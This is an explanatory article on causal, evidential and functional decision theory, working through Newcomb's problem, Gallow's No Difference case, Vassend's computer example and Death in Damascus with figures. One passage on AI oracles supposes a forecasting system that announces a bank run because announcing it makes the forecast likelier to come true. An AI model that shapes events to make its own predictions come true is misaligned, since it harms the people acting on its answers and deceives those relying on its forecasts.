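# Causal decision theory and agents that cannot influence the outcome, in predictor and oracle problems

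## Causal influence and the three decision theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Philosophers including Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s in response to Newcomb's problem, in which an act can be excellent news about the world without improving it. Under the main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose whichever act would be the best news. Under a more recent rival, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside another person's model of the agent.

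These theories disagree mostly in cases where an agent has no influence over something it cares about, such as a prediction that somebody has already made. Such cases also matter in AI safety, where researchers have proposed question-answering systems that treat their answers as having no effect on the world. An agent that lacks influence is in a very different position from one that has influence but ignores it, even though the two may make the same calculations.

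### Acts, states and expected utility

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out. The act and the state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results.

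The difficulty lies in choosing the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. If passing is worth 100, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%, then studying is worth 70 and not studying is worth 30. The student's mistake is to use the same probability of passing for both acts, which makes studying look 10 points worse whatever that probability is.

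So the agent needs the probability of each state *if* it performs the act, and the "if" has more than one reading. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present EDT, CDT and FDT as three readings of the "if" within a single formula. Write u(a, s) for the utility of doing act a in state s, and sum over the states:

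EDT: Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT, by intervention: Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

CDT, by imaging: Σ Pₐ(s) · u(a, s)

FDT: Σ P(s | do(F = a)) · u(a, s)

In the EDT formula, P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, which is the agent's credence in s and a together divided by its credence in a. It measures how likely the agent would consider state s after learning that it had done a.

The expression do(a) stands for an intervention, a device that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to a while cutting the act's links to its usual causes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the operation out for a simple case. A hidden state h influences both the agent's act a and the result e, so the joint probability splits into three factors:

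P(h, a, e) = P(h) · P(a | h) · P(e | h, a)

Intervening on the act deletes the middle factor, the one that describes how the hidden state produces the act. What remains gives

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(h) · P(e | h, a),

where conditioning on the act would give

P(e | a) = Σ P(h | a) · P(e | h, a).

CDT and EDT differ only in the probability they use for the hidden state h when evaluating an act a. An EDT agent uses P(h | a), treating its own act as evidence about h, while a CDT agent uses P(h) because the act has no effect on h.

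Causal expected value can also be defined by imaging, which uses possible worlds. An imaging function takes a world and an act and returns a probability for each world that might result if the agent performed that act there. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* interprets these probabilities as the act's tendency to bring each world about. The imaged credence Pₐ(s) is the average, over all the worlds the agent thinks possible, of how likely s would be if the agent did a. Lewis and Skyrms instead weighted each act's value by credences in hypotheses about what depends on what. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* proves that the imaging formula agrees with theirs under certain assumptions, one of which is that the agent has no illicit evidence about the future. An agent with news from the future violates that assumption, so the two formulas may give different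 values for its acts.

In the FDT formula, F is the output of the agent's decision procedure, treated as a fact of logic or mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. Neither causes the other's answer, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently would imagine both displays changing. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no one has a general method for discovering logical links like this one. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider this a serious gap because, although an experimenter can estimate the effect of an act by assigning acts at random, nobody can say even in principle what experiment would measure the effect of a change in logic.

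### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

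In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) spells out some conditions that usually go unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them, and the agent then has ample time to think. Nothing the agent knows or notices while thinking should change its credence, conditional on either choice, that the forecast is right.

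Utility here is measured in dollars. Under EDT, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 if the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent two-boxes, the probability is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. FDT gives the same figures. Under CDT, the agent's credence p that the box is full is the same for both acts.

| Theory | Chance of a full box if the agent one-boxes | Chance of a full box if it two-boxes | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
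|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | p | p | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Under CDT, two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the two theories conflict even if the predictor is far from perfect.

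A causal graph makes the disagreement easier to see. The agent's decision rule is at the top. It has an arrow to the act and, because the predictor studied the agent, another to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents each have an arrow to the payoff. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction.

EDT leaves every link in place, so the agent can infer its rule from its act, the prediction from the rule, and the money from the prediction. CDT cuts the link from the rule to the act. The act then carries no information about its usual causes or the prediction, and its only remaining link to the payoff is the direct one, worth $1,000. Under FDT the agent intervenes on the rule itself. This cuts the links from whatever normally shapes the rule but keeps the links from the rule to the act and the prediction, so the act and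 the prediction change together.

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, as a second problem shows. In the smoking lesion problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, so having the lesion costs $980,000 in expectation. EDT in its standard form therefore recommends against smoking if the agent's smoking would raise its credence in having the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points. A CDT agent smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor's forecast, does not contain a model of the agent's reasoning.

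The tickle defence is a well-known attempt to bring EDT into line with CDT. If the agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction, and the agent can introspect on them, then the choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT also favours two-boxing. Neal's condition on what the agent may learn while thinking rules this out by stipulation, because it requires the choice to remain informative until the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who doubt that real people know their own minds well enough for the defence to work.

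Philosophers disagree about which answer is right. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, which Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Defenders of CDT reply that each of those people gave up $1,000 for nothing, and that the set-up rewards an irrational disposition. They can accept that it is wise to cultivate that disposition before the predictor makes its prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the act it predicts, whatever the reasoning behind it, so an agent need only be predictably a one-boxer to collect the money.

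Part of this dispute is about whether to consider the influence of the agent's choice or of the agent's decision theory. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the decision theory a node in the causal graph, with an arrow to the prediction. He then imagines a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory. A population of CDT followers would earn more than a population of EDT followers only if switching from EDT to CDT raised the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, here one in a thousand. If the predictor had any real ability to detect how people decide, the increase would be greater than that. The policy-maker would then do better to teach EDT, even though no individual choice in the same graph affects any prediction.

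CDT does not recommend two-boxing in every problem with a good predictor. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that a participant could not then tell whether they were the person or the simulation. A simulated participant's choice causes the box to be full or empty. Suppose the participant considers the two possibilities equally likely and wants the real person to end up rich in either case. One-boxing then has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected cost of $500, so CDT recommends it. The same theory gives a different recommendation here because the agent may be able to influence the prediction.

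### Three situations that look alike

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot affect the prediction or whether the million is in the box, but it can still affect its own payoff by taking or leaving the $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, because doing so brings about $1,000 more than taking one.

An agent may instead be unable to affect anything it cares about. Suppose a predictor has put equal sums in two boxes and the agent may take either one. The choice affects which box the agent gets but not how much money, so CDT values the acts equally. EDT may still rank one act higher if taking that box is evidence that the sum is larger.

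The student with the exam is in neither position, because studying would change his chance of passing, and his reasoning leaves this out. He argues, as two-boxers do, that one act does better by a fixed amount whichever state obtains. By causal standards, this form of argument is sound in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's act does not cause the state, but it fails for the student, whose act does. Telling the two cases apart requires facts about what the act causes, which the arithmetic does not include.

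The label "non-influencing agent" could describe either an agent with no power over an outcome or one that reasons as though it had none, so it is of little use unless the writer specifies which. An agent with no influence can safely rely on a correct causal calculation, which will show that it has none. But when an agent ignores influence it does have, its choices still have effects that it didn't consider.

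A follower of CDT can end up in the student's position by accident. The intervention do(a) recalculates only what lies downstream of the act *in the agent's model*. If the model lacks an arrow for a real causal link, the agent will maximise expected utility as if its act had fewer effects than it does. A designer could also cause this error deliberately, for instance by having an AI system remove the links from its act to other agents' decisions in its model before it calculates expected utility.

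### Predictors, oracles and AI oracles

All three kinds of forecaster issue statements about the future, and they differ in the direction of causation.

A predictor, in the sense used in Newcomb's problem, forecasts an agent's choice from evidence about the agent that exists before the choice. The agent's character or decision rule causes both the forecast and the act. The forecast may have large effects, such as putting a million dollars in a box, but the act has no effect on the forecast.

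Philosophers also discuss a stranger kind of oracle, one that reports the future. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge caused by the later events it concerns, and calls its source "the oracle", which might be a time traveller or a crystal ball. Because the event causes the earlier report, an act that helps bring about the event is also a cause of the report, even if the agent heard the report before acting. Neal's conditions exclude such foreknowledge from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has to infer what the agent will do.

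An AI oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. Like a predictor, it works from data about the past and has no access to the future. The relevant causal influence runs from its answer to what people do after reading it, and sometimes on to the event in question. Unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, who faces a forecaster, an AI oracle is itself the forecaster, and its act is giving an answer.

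Ordinary CDT counts the effects of that act as it would any other act's, including effects that pass through other people's decisions. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online explainer sympathetic to theories like FDT, gives the example of an election that stands at 50,220 votes to 50,833. On a causal calculation, one more person voting for the trailing candidate brings that candidate's total to 50,221, or to 50,222 if seeing that person vote would cause someone else to vote the same way.

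The same holds for an announced prediction. Suppose an AI system must forecast whether there will be a run on a bank, and its only goal is to be right. If it announces a run, frightened customers make one 97% likely. If it announces no run, the chance of one falls to 10%, so that forecast has a 90% chance of being right. A system that followed CDT with an accurate causal model would announce the run, and so help cause it, because that forecast is more likely to be right. A system that ignored its influence would use the same probability of a run for both answers, say the 20% chance if nobody made a forecast, and would announce no run. Following CDT therefore does not by itself make a forecaster indifferent to the effects of its forecasts. To make it indifferent, a designer would have to remove the announcement's effects from the system's model, change the rule by which the system evaluates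 its answers, or ensure that the announcement has no effect.

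## Acts that cannot change the outcome

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the case of two equally filled boxes a precise form, under the name No Difference.

The agent may take the left box or the right box, but not both. Yesterday a predictor forecast which box the agent would take. If the predictor forecast the left box, it put $100 in each box, and if it forecast the right box, it put $10 in each. The agent cannot see inside the boxes, cares only about money, and is certain that the forecast is correct.

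Under EDT, taking the left box is worth $100, because it would be conclusive evidence that both boxes hold $100. Taking the right box is worth $10, so an EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead. An imperfect predictor can also produce this preference. If the predictor is right with probability r, whichever box the agent takes, the left box is worth 100r + 10(1 − r), the right box is worth 10r + 100(1 − r), and the difference is 90(2r − 1). At 90% accuracy, the values are $91 and $19, so the agent would pay up to $72.

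Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor forecast the left box. Under CDT, taking the left box is worth 100p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 90p. Taking the right box is worth the same whatever p is, because the two boxes always contain the same amount. Since the agent is certain that the forecast is correct, p is also its credence that it will take the left box. If it thinks it is 80% likely to do so, both acts are worth $82, and if 20% likely, both are worth $28.

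Under FDT, the answer depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs the agent's decision procedure, or consults an accurate model of it, the agent supposes that the forecast would change along with the procedure's output. "Left" is then worth $100 and "right" $10, as under EDT.

### Predictors that do not model the agent

A predictor can be reliable without knowing anything about how the agent reasons. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies on the agent's nationality, because Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. Other predictors might look up the agent's past choices, or paint a box in the agent's favourite colour. None of them does anything like running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill argues that, on the most natural reading of FDT, the link between act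 and forecast is then only a statistical correlation, which an FDT agent ignores just as a CDT agent does. In No Difference, an FDT agent facing such a predictor would be indifferent between the boxes.

The statement of FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) fits this reading. The agent imagines every instance of its algorithm changing together, and a record of someone's nationality is not an instance of any algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction with two pink calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If they share a colour by coincidence, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

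Predictors of this kind are also the only ones anybody could build today. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories using biographical facts and crude brain measurements, then predicts that each person will make the more common choice in their category. Suppose such a predictor is right 70% of the time in No Difference. For an EDT agent, the left box is worth $73 and the right box $37, so it would pay up to $36 for the left, while an FDT agent would pay nothing. If the EDT agent knew its own category and what the predictor forecasts for people in it, it would know what the boxes held, and EDT would also value them equally.

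MacAskill thinks this damages FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method. He reports that Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, suggested accepting that the agent should two-box against the cruder predictors. That reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the claim that FDT captures what one-boxers find attractive.

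Until someone can say when a forecast depends on a decision procedure, FDT also gives clear advice in No Difference only in extreme cases. In a case between the extremes, a predictor might have studied a thousand earlier agents who reasoned much as this one does, without ever modelling this one. MacAskill points out that one could gradually turn a simple physical process into a sophisticated predictor, and that at some point in the series a tiny change would have to reverse FDT's advice. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where an ordinary calculator omits one, and omit it where the ordinary one shows it. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to the people who use the foreign calculator.

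### The illusion of control

Gallow grants that taking the left box is intuitive but argues that the intuition rests on an illusion. As a wavering agent leans left, it gains evidence that it will take the left box, so it should become more confident that the boxes hold $100. It should become less confident if it leans right instead. The agent therefore controls what it is rational for it to believe about the money, and according to Gallow, people mistake this for control over the money itself.

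To dispel the illusion, Gallow proposes considering the choice from the point of view of a friend who can see into the boxes. Whether the friend sees $100 in both or $10 in both, the friend has no reason to hope that the agent goes left rather than right. If the agent follows EDT and pays most of $90 for the left box, the friend will think the money is wasted in either case, because the right box holds just as much and is free.

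An evidentialist can answer that the friend has information the agent lacks, and that an agent has to choose on its own evidence. But the friend would give the same advice whatever the boxes held, and the agent can work that out without hearing it. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the left box costs $50. An EDT agent pays, because $91 less $50 is more than $19. Yet it knows that if the friend first told it the contents, the only fact it is unsure of, it would refuse to pay anything, whichever sum the friend named.

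David Lewis called this sort of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news". Evidentialists can reply that the left box was worth paying for only while the choice was evidence about the contents, which it would no longer be after the friend's announcement. The friend test illustrates the causal view, but it compares the acts while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, and the two sides disagree about whether to do that. Gallow does not expect everyone to accept the lesson, and claims only that any causal decision theorist should.

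### Who ends up richer

Evidentialists can also argue, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that people who follow their advice end up richer. People who take the left box go home with $100, while those who take the right box go home with $10.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow presents this argument as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe says Erica ended up richer because she had more money in front of her. To show that the richer player may not have chosen better, Chloe recalls an earlier game with two transparent boxes, in which a player could take the left box alone or both. Erica's left box was empty. Another player, Fred, saw $1,000,000 in his left box and took only that box, leaving the $1,000 he could see in the other. Fred finished richer than Erica, but both women think he chose badly.

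Erica replies that Fred knew what was in his box and so faced a different choice from hers. On her view, people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence and desires, and among those people, the ones who reason as she does get richer. This seems a fair answer to the Fred example. But in No Difference, those who go left and those who go right start with the same evidence, so the causalist needs another reason to discount the $90 gap.

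Chloe asks what the players' choices contribute to their winnings. She points out that the predictor could make all its forecasts for a long series of games before the first one began. In No Difference, a player who goes left a thousand times would then have $100,000 waiting from the start, and a player who goes right a thousand times would have $10,000. Neither player adds to the total by choosing one box over the other. Chloe concludes that rational choosers create more wealth but do not necessarily end up with more.

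She turns this into a measure by taking the average amount the agent would expect to receive from each act over many repetitions and subtracting what the other act would have earned in those same repetitions. In No Difference, an agent who goes left earns $100 and would have earned the same by going right, while an agent who goes right earns $10 and would have earned the same by going left. Both acts score zero, in agreement with CDT.

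Another of Chloe's examples helps explain why someone might prefer this measure. She imagines the predictor paying the million into a player's bank account the day before the choice. Suppose, similarly, that in No Difference the predictor paid either $100 or $10 into the agent's account yesterday, and today the agent must press one of two buttons connected to nothing. Pressing the left button is still excellent news about the balance, but it would be odd to say that the agent earned $90 by pressing it.

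Erica uses a game with two envelopes to show a drawback of Chloe's measure. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the player would take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Players who take X average $10, which is $10 less than Y would have given them. Players who take Y get $20, but X would have given them $90 on average, so by Chloe's measure they squander $70. Chloe therefore recommends X, although the people who take it end up with half as much. Erica thinks this is silly, but Chloe accepts it. They agree on every figure and still disagree about which player did well, so the argument from riches is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share its standard of success.

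### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case for FDT on the claim that its followers get more utility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He doubts this claim and thinks its truth depends on how one measures success.

No Difference, with a $1 charge for the left box, illustrates his point. Suppose the predictor models the agent. Of two agents who both have $100 in each box, the one who follows CDT takes the free box and leaves with $100, while the one who follows FDT pays for the left box and leaves with $99. But if we compare all FDT followers with all CDT followers, the FDT followers nearly always find $100 in each box and leave with $99, while the CDT followers nearly always leave with $10.

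Schwarz accepts that the wider comparison would interest an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But the result would still depend on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might offer worse options to agents known to follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. They claim FDT is superior only where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand, and they admit that they cannot yet define this class of problems precisely. Schwarz replies that a defender of CDT would call Newcomb's problem unfair by the same test, because the payoff there also depends on box contents that the agent cannot affect. He sees no neutral definition of fairness under which FDT always does better.

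Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT's followers do worse on any sensible measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a worse life than a follower of CDT would. One commenter objected that the story becomes inconsistent if every father is certain to choose as his son does. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the choices were likely to match.

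In MacAskill's more extreme example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that it forecast "right" and therefore put the bomb in the left box. FDT recommends the left box, since an agent whose procedure output "left" would almost certainly have found no bomb there. Demski defends this recommendation by arguing that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent found the note. By those probabilities, going left saves $100 in all but a tiny share of cases. MacAskill thinks an agent who knows exactly what each act will cause should choose the act with the better result.

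Schwarz's more technical objection is that FDT asks an agent to suppose something impossible. FDT treats a procedure's output as a mathematical fact, so an agent that imagines a different output is imagining a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that the procedure outputs "left" when it really outputs "right" would imply both that the boxes hold $100 and that they hold $10. Schwarz adds that an agent who supposed this while remaining certain of basic arithmetic would no longer have coherent probabilities. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* addresses this problem, which FDT's proponents acknowledge.

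Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. The comparison fits an agent that is still deliberating and does not yet know its output. But it does not determine which other facts should change when the agent imagines a different output, and FDT's figures of $100 and $10 in No Difference depend entirely on which facts change.

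Schwarz does not deny that a disposition to act as FDT recommends can be useful, for instance against blackmail, but he would produce it by changing what agents want. A CDT agent that is proud enough to hate giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its partner will cooperate. The same method works in No Difference. A CDT agent that slightly prefers the left would take the left box, and would find $100 in it if the predictor knew about that preference.

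### Ties and small fees

When two acts tie, CDT permits either, so the agent's choice must depend on something else, perhaps habit, a whim, or the order in which the options are listed. In No Difference, the predictor has also forecast how this tie-breaker will affect the choice. Two agents can therefore both follow CDT correctly and find different sums of money, because one tends to choose the left option in a tie and the other the right. Under CDT, neither agent has reason to regret its choice.

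As with one-boxing, CDT can favour acquiring the right habit before the predictor examines the agent. At that point, switching with certainty from breaking ties rightwards to breaking them leftwards would be worth $90.

A small fee removes the tie. The table shows what happens if the left box costs $1, where p is again the credence that the predictor forecast the left box.

| Theory | Left box, free | Right box | Left box with a $1 fee | Choice with the fee |
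|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $100 | $10 | $99 | Left |
| CDT | $10 + $90p | $10 + $90p | $9 + $90p | Right |
| FDT, if the predictor models the agent | $100 | $10 | $99 | Left |
| FDT, if the predictor uses an unrelated trait | $10 + $90p | $10 + $90p | $9 + $90p | Right |

The CDT agent now takes the right box, a competent predictor foresees this, and the agent finds $10. A fee of one cent would have the same effect. An EDT agent pays the dollar as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.6% of the time. CDT gives no weight to the correlation between the act and the money, so even the smallest causal difference settles the choice. Anyone who can attach a trivial fee or reward to one of the boxes can therefore determine which one a CDT agent takes.

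### Leaving a working computer alone

No act in No Difference changes the sum in the boxes. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, considers a choice in which only one act leaves things as they are and the others do harm. In the example, a computer occasionally freezes, and its owner knows nothing about repairs and has no repair shop nearby, so the sensible course is to leave it alone. Unlike the agent in No Difference, the owner can easily affect the outcome.

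Vassend believes that people reach this conclusion from two claims, without estimating any exact probabilities:

- Leaving the computer alone will not affect how likely it is to work.
- Interfering with it in any way will make it less likely to work.

A simple model makes both claims precise. A hidden condition in the machine is equally likely to be in either of two states. A component also has two settings and normally tracks the condition, and the machine works exactly when the two match. Vassend gives no figures, but suppose they match 90% of the time, so the untouched machine works with probability 0.9. The owner can force the component into one setting, force it into the other, or leave it alone and see a film. Forcing the component cuts its link to the hidden condition, so the two then match only by chance and the machine works with probability 0.5.

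In the version of CDT that Vassend uses, an act is an operation on the causal graph, and going to see a film is an operation that changes nothing. The probability that the machine works stays at 0.9 if the owner goes to the film and drops to 0.5 if the owner interferes in either way. Both claims hold, and CDT recommends the film.

In EDT, the natural way to say that an act is irrelevant to an outcome is to say that learning of the act would not change the outcome's probability. Write W for "the machine works", N for doing nothing, and A₁ and A₂ for the two ways of interfering. The claims become

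P(W | N) = P(W)

P(W | A₁) < P(W) and P(W | A₂) < P(W).

Vassend argues that these cannot all be true. Informally, the owner's overall probability that the machine will work should be an average of its probabilities under the three acts, weighted by how likely each act is. An average cannot equal the highest of the numbers averaged if some of the others are lower.

The proof covers any number of acts and outcomes. Let V be the expected utility of the situation before the agent supposes that it does any particular act, and let V(A) be the expected utility given act A. The proof also assumes what Vassend calls Probabilistic Extendability, which requires that the acts can be assigned probabilities Q so that the agent's overall probabilities are the averages of its conditional ones, weighted by Q. The agent need not have credences about its own acts. Vassend motivates the requirement with a student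 who thinks she has a 20% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not, but is 90% confident of passing. Her opinions are irrational because no probabilities for studying and not studying could reconcile them.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. For every interfering act A, the second claim gives V(A) < V.
2. Multiply both sides by the probability of that act, to get Q(A) · V(A) < Q(A) · V.
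3. Add up these inequalities for all the interfering acts.
4. Add Q(N) · V(N) to the left side and Q(N) · V to the right. By the first claim these are equal, so the inequality survives.
5. By Extendability the left side is now V. The probabilities Q add up to 1, so the right side is V as well. The result is V < V, which is impossible.

### A gap in the proof

The second step is valid only if Q(A) is greater than zero, because multiplying both sides of a strict inequality by zero gives 0 < 0, which is false. The proof also requires the sum in the third step to be strictly less, which it is if at least one interfering act has a positive probability. If none does, the two sides are equal, and the argument ends with V = V.

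The computer shows the exception clearly. Let t be the total probability of interfering. The overall probability that the machine works is then

0.5t + 0.9(1 − t) = 0.9 − 0.4t.

If there is a 25% chance that the owner will tinker, the overall probability is 0.8. Doing nothing raises it to 0.9, which contradicts the first claim. The overall probability equals 0.9 only when t, the chance of tinkering, is zero, so an owner who is certain to do nothing can hold both claims without contradiction.

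This affects the theorem as Vassend states it, because Extendability requires only that some suitable Q exist. If the first claim is true, the Q that gives doing nothing a probability of 1 is always suitable. The argument actually establishes that no other Q will work. Vassend does not require the interfering acts to have positive probability, and does not discuss an agent who is certain to do nothing. The usual definition of conditional probability leaves P(W | A) undefined when A has probability zero, but it cannot rule out this exception, because Vassend explicitly treats conditional probability as basic, so that it can exist for acts without probabilities of their own.

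Requiring Q to give some chance to at least one kind of interference would easily repair the proof, and the requirement is reasonable for someone who is still making up their mind. The conclusion is then that an EDT agent cannot hold both claims while it regards interfering as a real possibility. It can hold them once it has ruled interference out, but by then it no longer needs them to reach a decision.

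### Does evidential decision theory need both claims?

Even the repaired proof does not show that EDT gives bad advice. An EDT agent who thinks the machine has a 0.9 chance of working if left alone and a 0.5 chance otherwise will leave it alone. Vassend accepts that an EDT agent can reach the right verdict, but argues that the agent cannot reach it by the reasoning that makes it obvious.

An evidentialist can respond by adding the owner's act to the causal diagram and defining new conditional probabilities that match the results of each intervention. EDT then gives the right answer by ordinary conditioning. Vassend objects that the agent now uses two sets of probabilities, one for the system by itself and one for the system together with the agent's acts, and that only causal reasoning explains how the two sets are related. If evidentialists may build their probabilities this way, they can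 copy CDT's answer to any problem, including ones like the smoking lesion, and the two theories no longer disagree.

Others have told Vassend that EDT is only a theory of which acts are rational and does not have to take a position on either claim. Vassend replies that people often have to decide without the probabilities needed to calculate expected utility, and that a complete theory should explain the reasoning they use instead.

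The most promising response is to give up the first claim and say that doing nothing makes the machine more likely to work than the agent previously thought. Vassend admits that this is consistent and yields the right decision, but thinks the drawback is too great. If a computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it seems natural to put the chance of a trouble-free week at two in three. An evidentialist who might tinker with it has to choose a lower figure, and so cannot form a view about the computer without also forming one about their own behaviour.

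This drawback looks smaller than Vassend suggests. The computer's record comes from weeks in which nobody interfered with it, so it is evidence about how the computer performs when left alone. An evidentialist can set P(W | N) to match the record and let the overall probability of W be lower, since someone with a one in four chance of tinkering with a delicate machine should be less confident that it will be working next week.

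That applies to followers of CDT too. If they assign probabilities to their own acts, their overall credence that the machine will work is also 0.8. Vassend's version of CDT satisfies the first claim because it compares each act with how the system behaves apart from anything the agent might do, rather than with this overall credence. The theories therefore do differ, since CDT can directly represent an act as leaving a system alone, while EDT can only compare acts with one another. But those comparisons are all an agent needs to choose correctly here, which makes the argument weaker as a reason to reject EDT.

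Vassend first submitted a version of the paper in 2013 and reports that most of its journal reviewers over the years disliked it. Nobody appears to have published a reply.

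## Playing against a predictor one cannot influence

In No Difference, nothing the agent does can change how much money it gets. Its choice does affect the payoff in games where the payoff depends on whether that choice matches a forecast. The agent still cannot change the forecast, but it can bring about a match or a mismatch. CDT's advice then depends on what the agent expects itself to do, and in some of these games an agent that follows the advice loses money it could have kept by declining to play.

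### Death and cake in Damascus

*Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper published in 1978, retells an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which was completed weeks ago using highly reliable predictions. The man will die tomorrow if he is in the city the book names, and live if he is in the other city.

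Gallow works out the causal value of each city. Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and suppose the predictions are perfect. Let a be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, and d his credence that he will stay in Damascus. He is certain that Death will be wherever he goes, so a is also his credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Going to Aleppo would save him only if Death is in Damascus, and the reverse holds for staying:

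V(Aleppo) = d

V(Damascus) = a

Each city is worth the man's credence that he will go to the other one. If he is 80% confident of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.2 and Damascus 0.8, so CDT recommends Damascus. But as he becomes more inclined to stay in Damascus, his credence that he will go to Aleppo (a) falls and his credence that he will stay (d) rises. Once d passes one half, CDT recommends Aleppo. If the predictions are less reliable and are right with probability r, Damascus is better than Aleppo by (2r − 1)(a − d), so the recommendation still switches at the same point for any r above one half. Armendt (2019) observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that the only new information may come from the deliberation itself.

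In the happier version, a fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted the man would go. Going to Aleppo is worth a and going to Damascus is worth d, so CDT recommends whichever city he already thinks is more likely to have the cake. CDT therefore gives opposite advice to two people who want the same thing if one is 51% confident that the cake is in Aleppo and the other is 51% confident that it is in Damascus. Both can expect to find cake if they follow the advice.

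Gallow thinks this sensitivity to self-prediction is a defect in both cases, because permission to do something should not lapse just because someone acts on it. But he defends the values themselves. A friend who could see Death waiting in Aleppo would think the choice mattered and would badly want the man to stay in Damascus. The man's position is the opposite of the agent's in No Difference. He will expect to die whatever he decides, yet going to the other city would save him.

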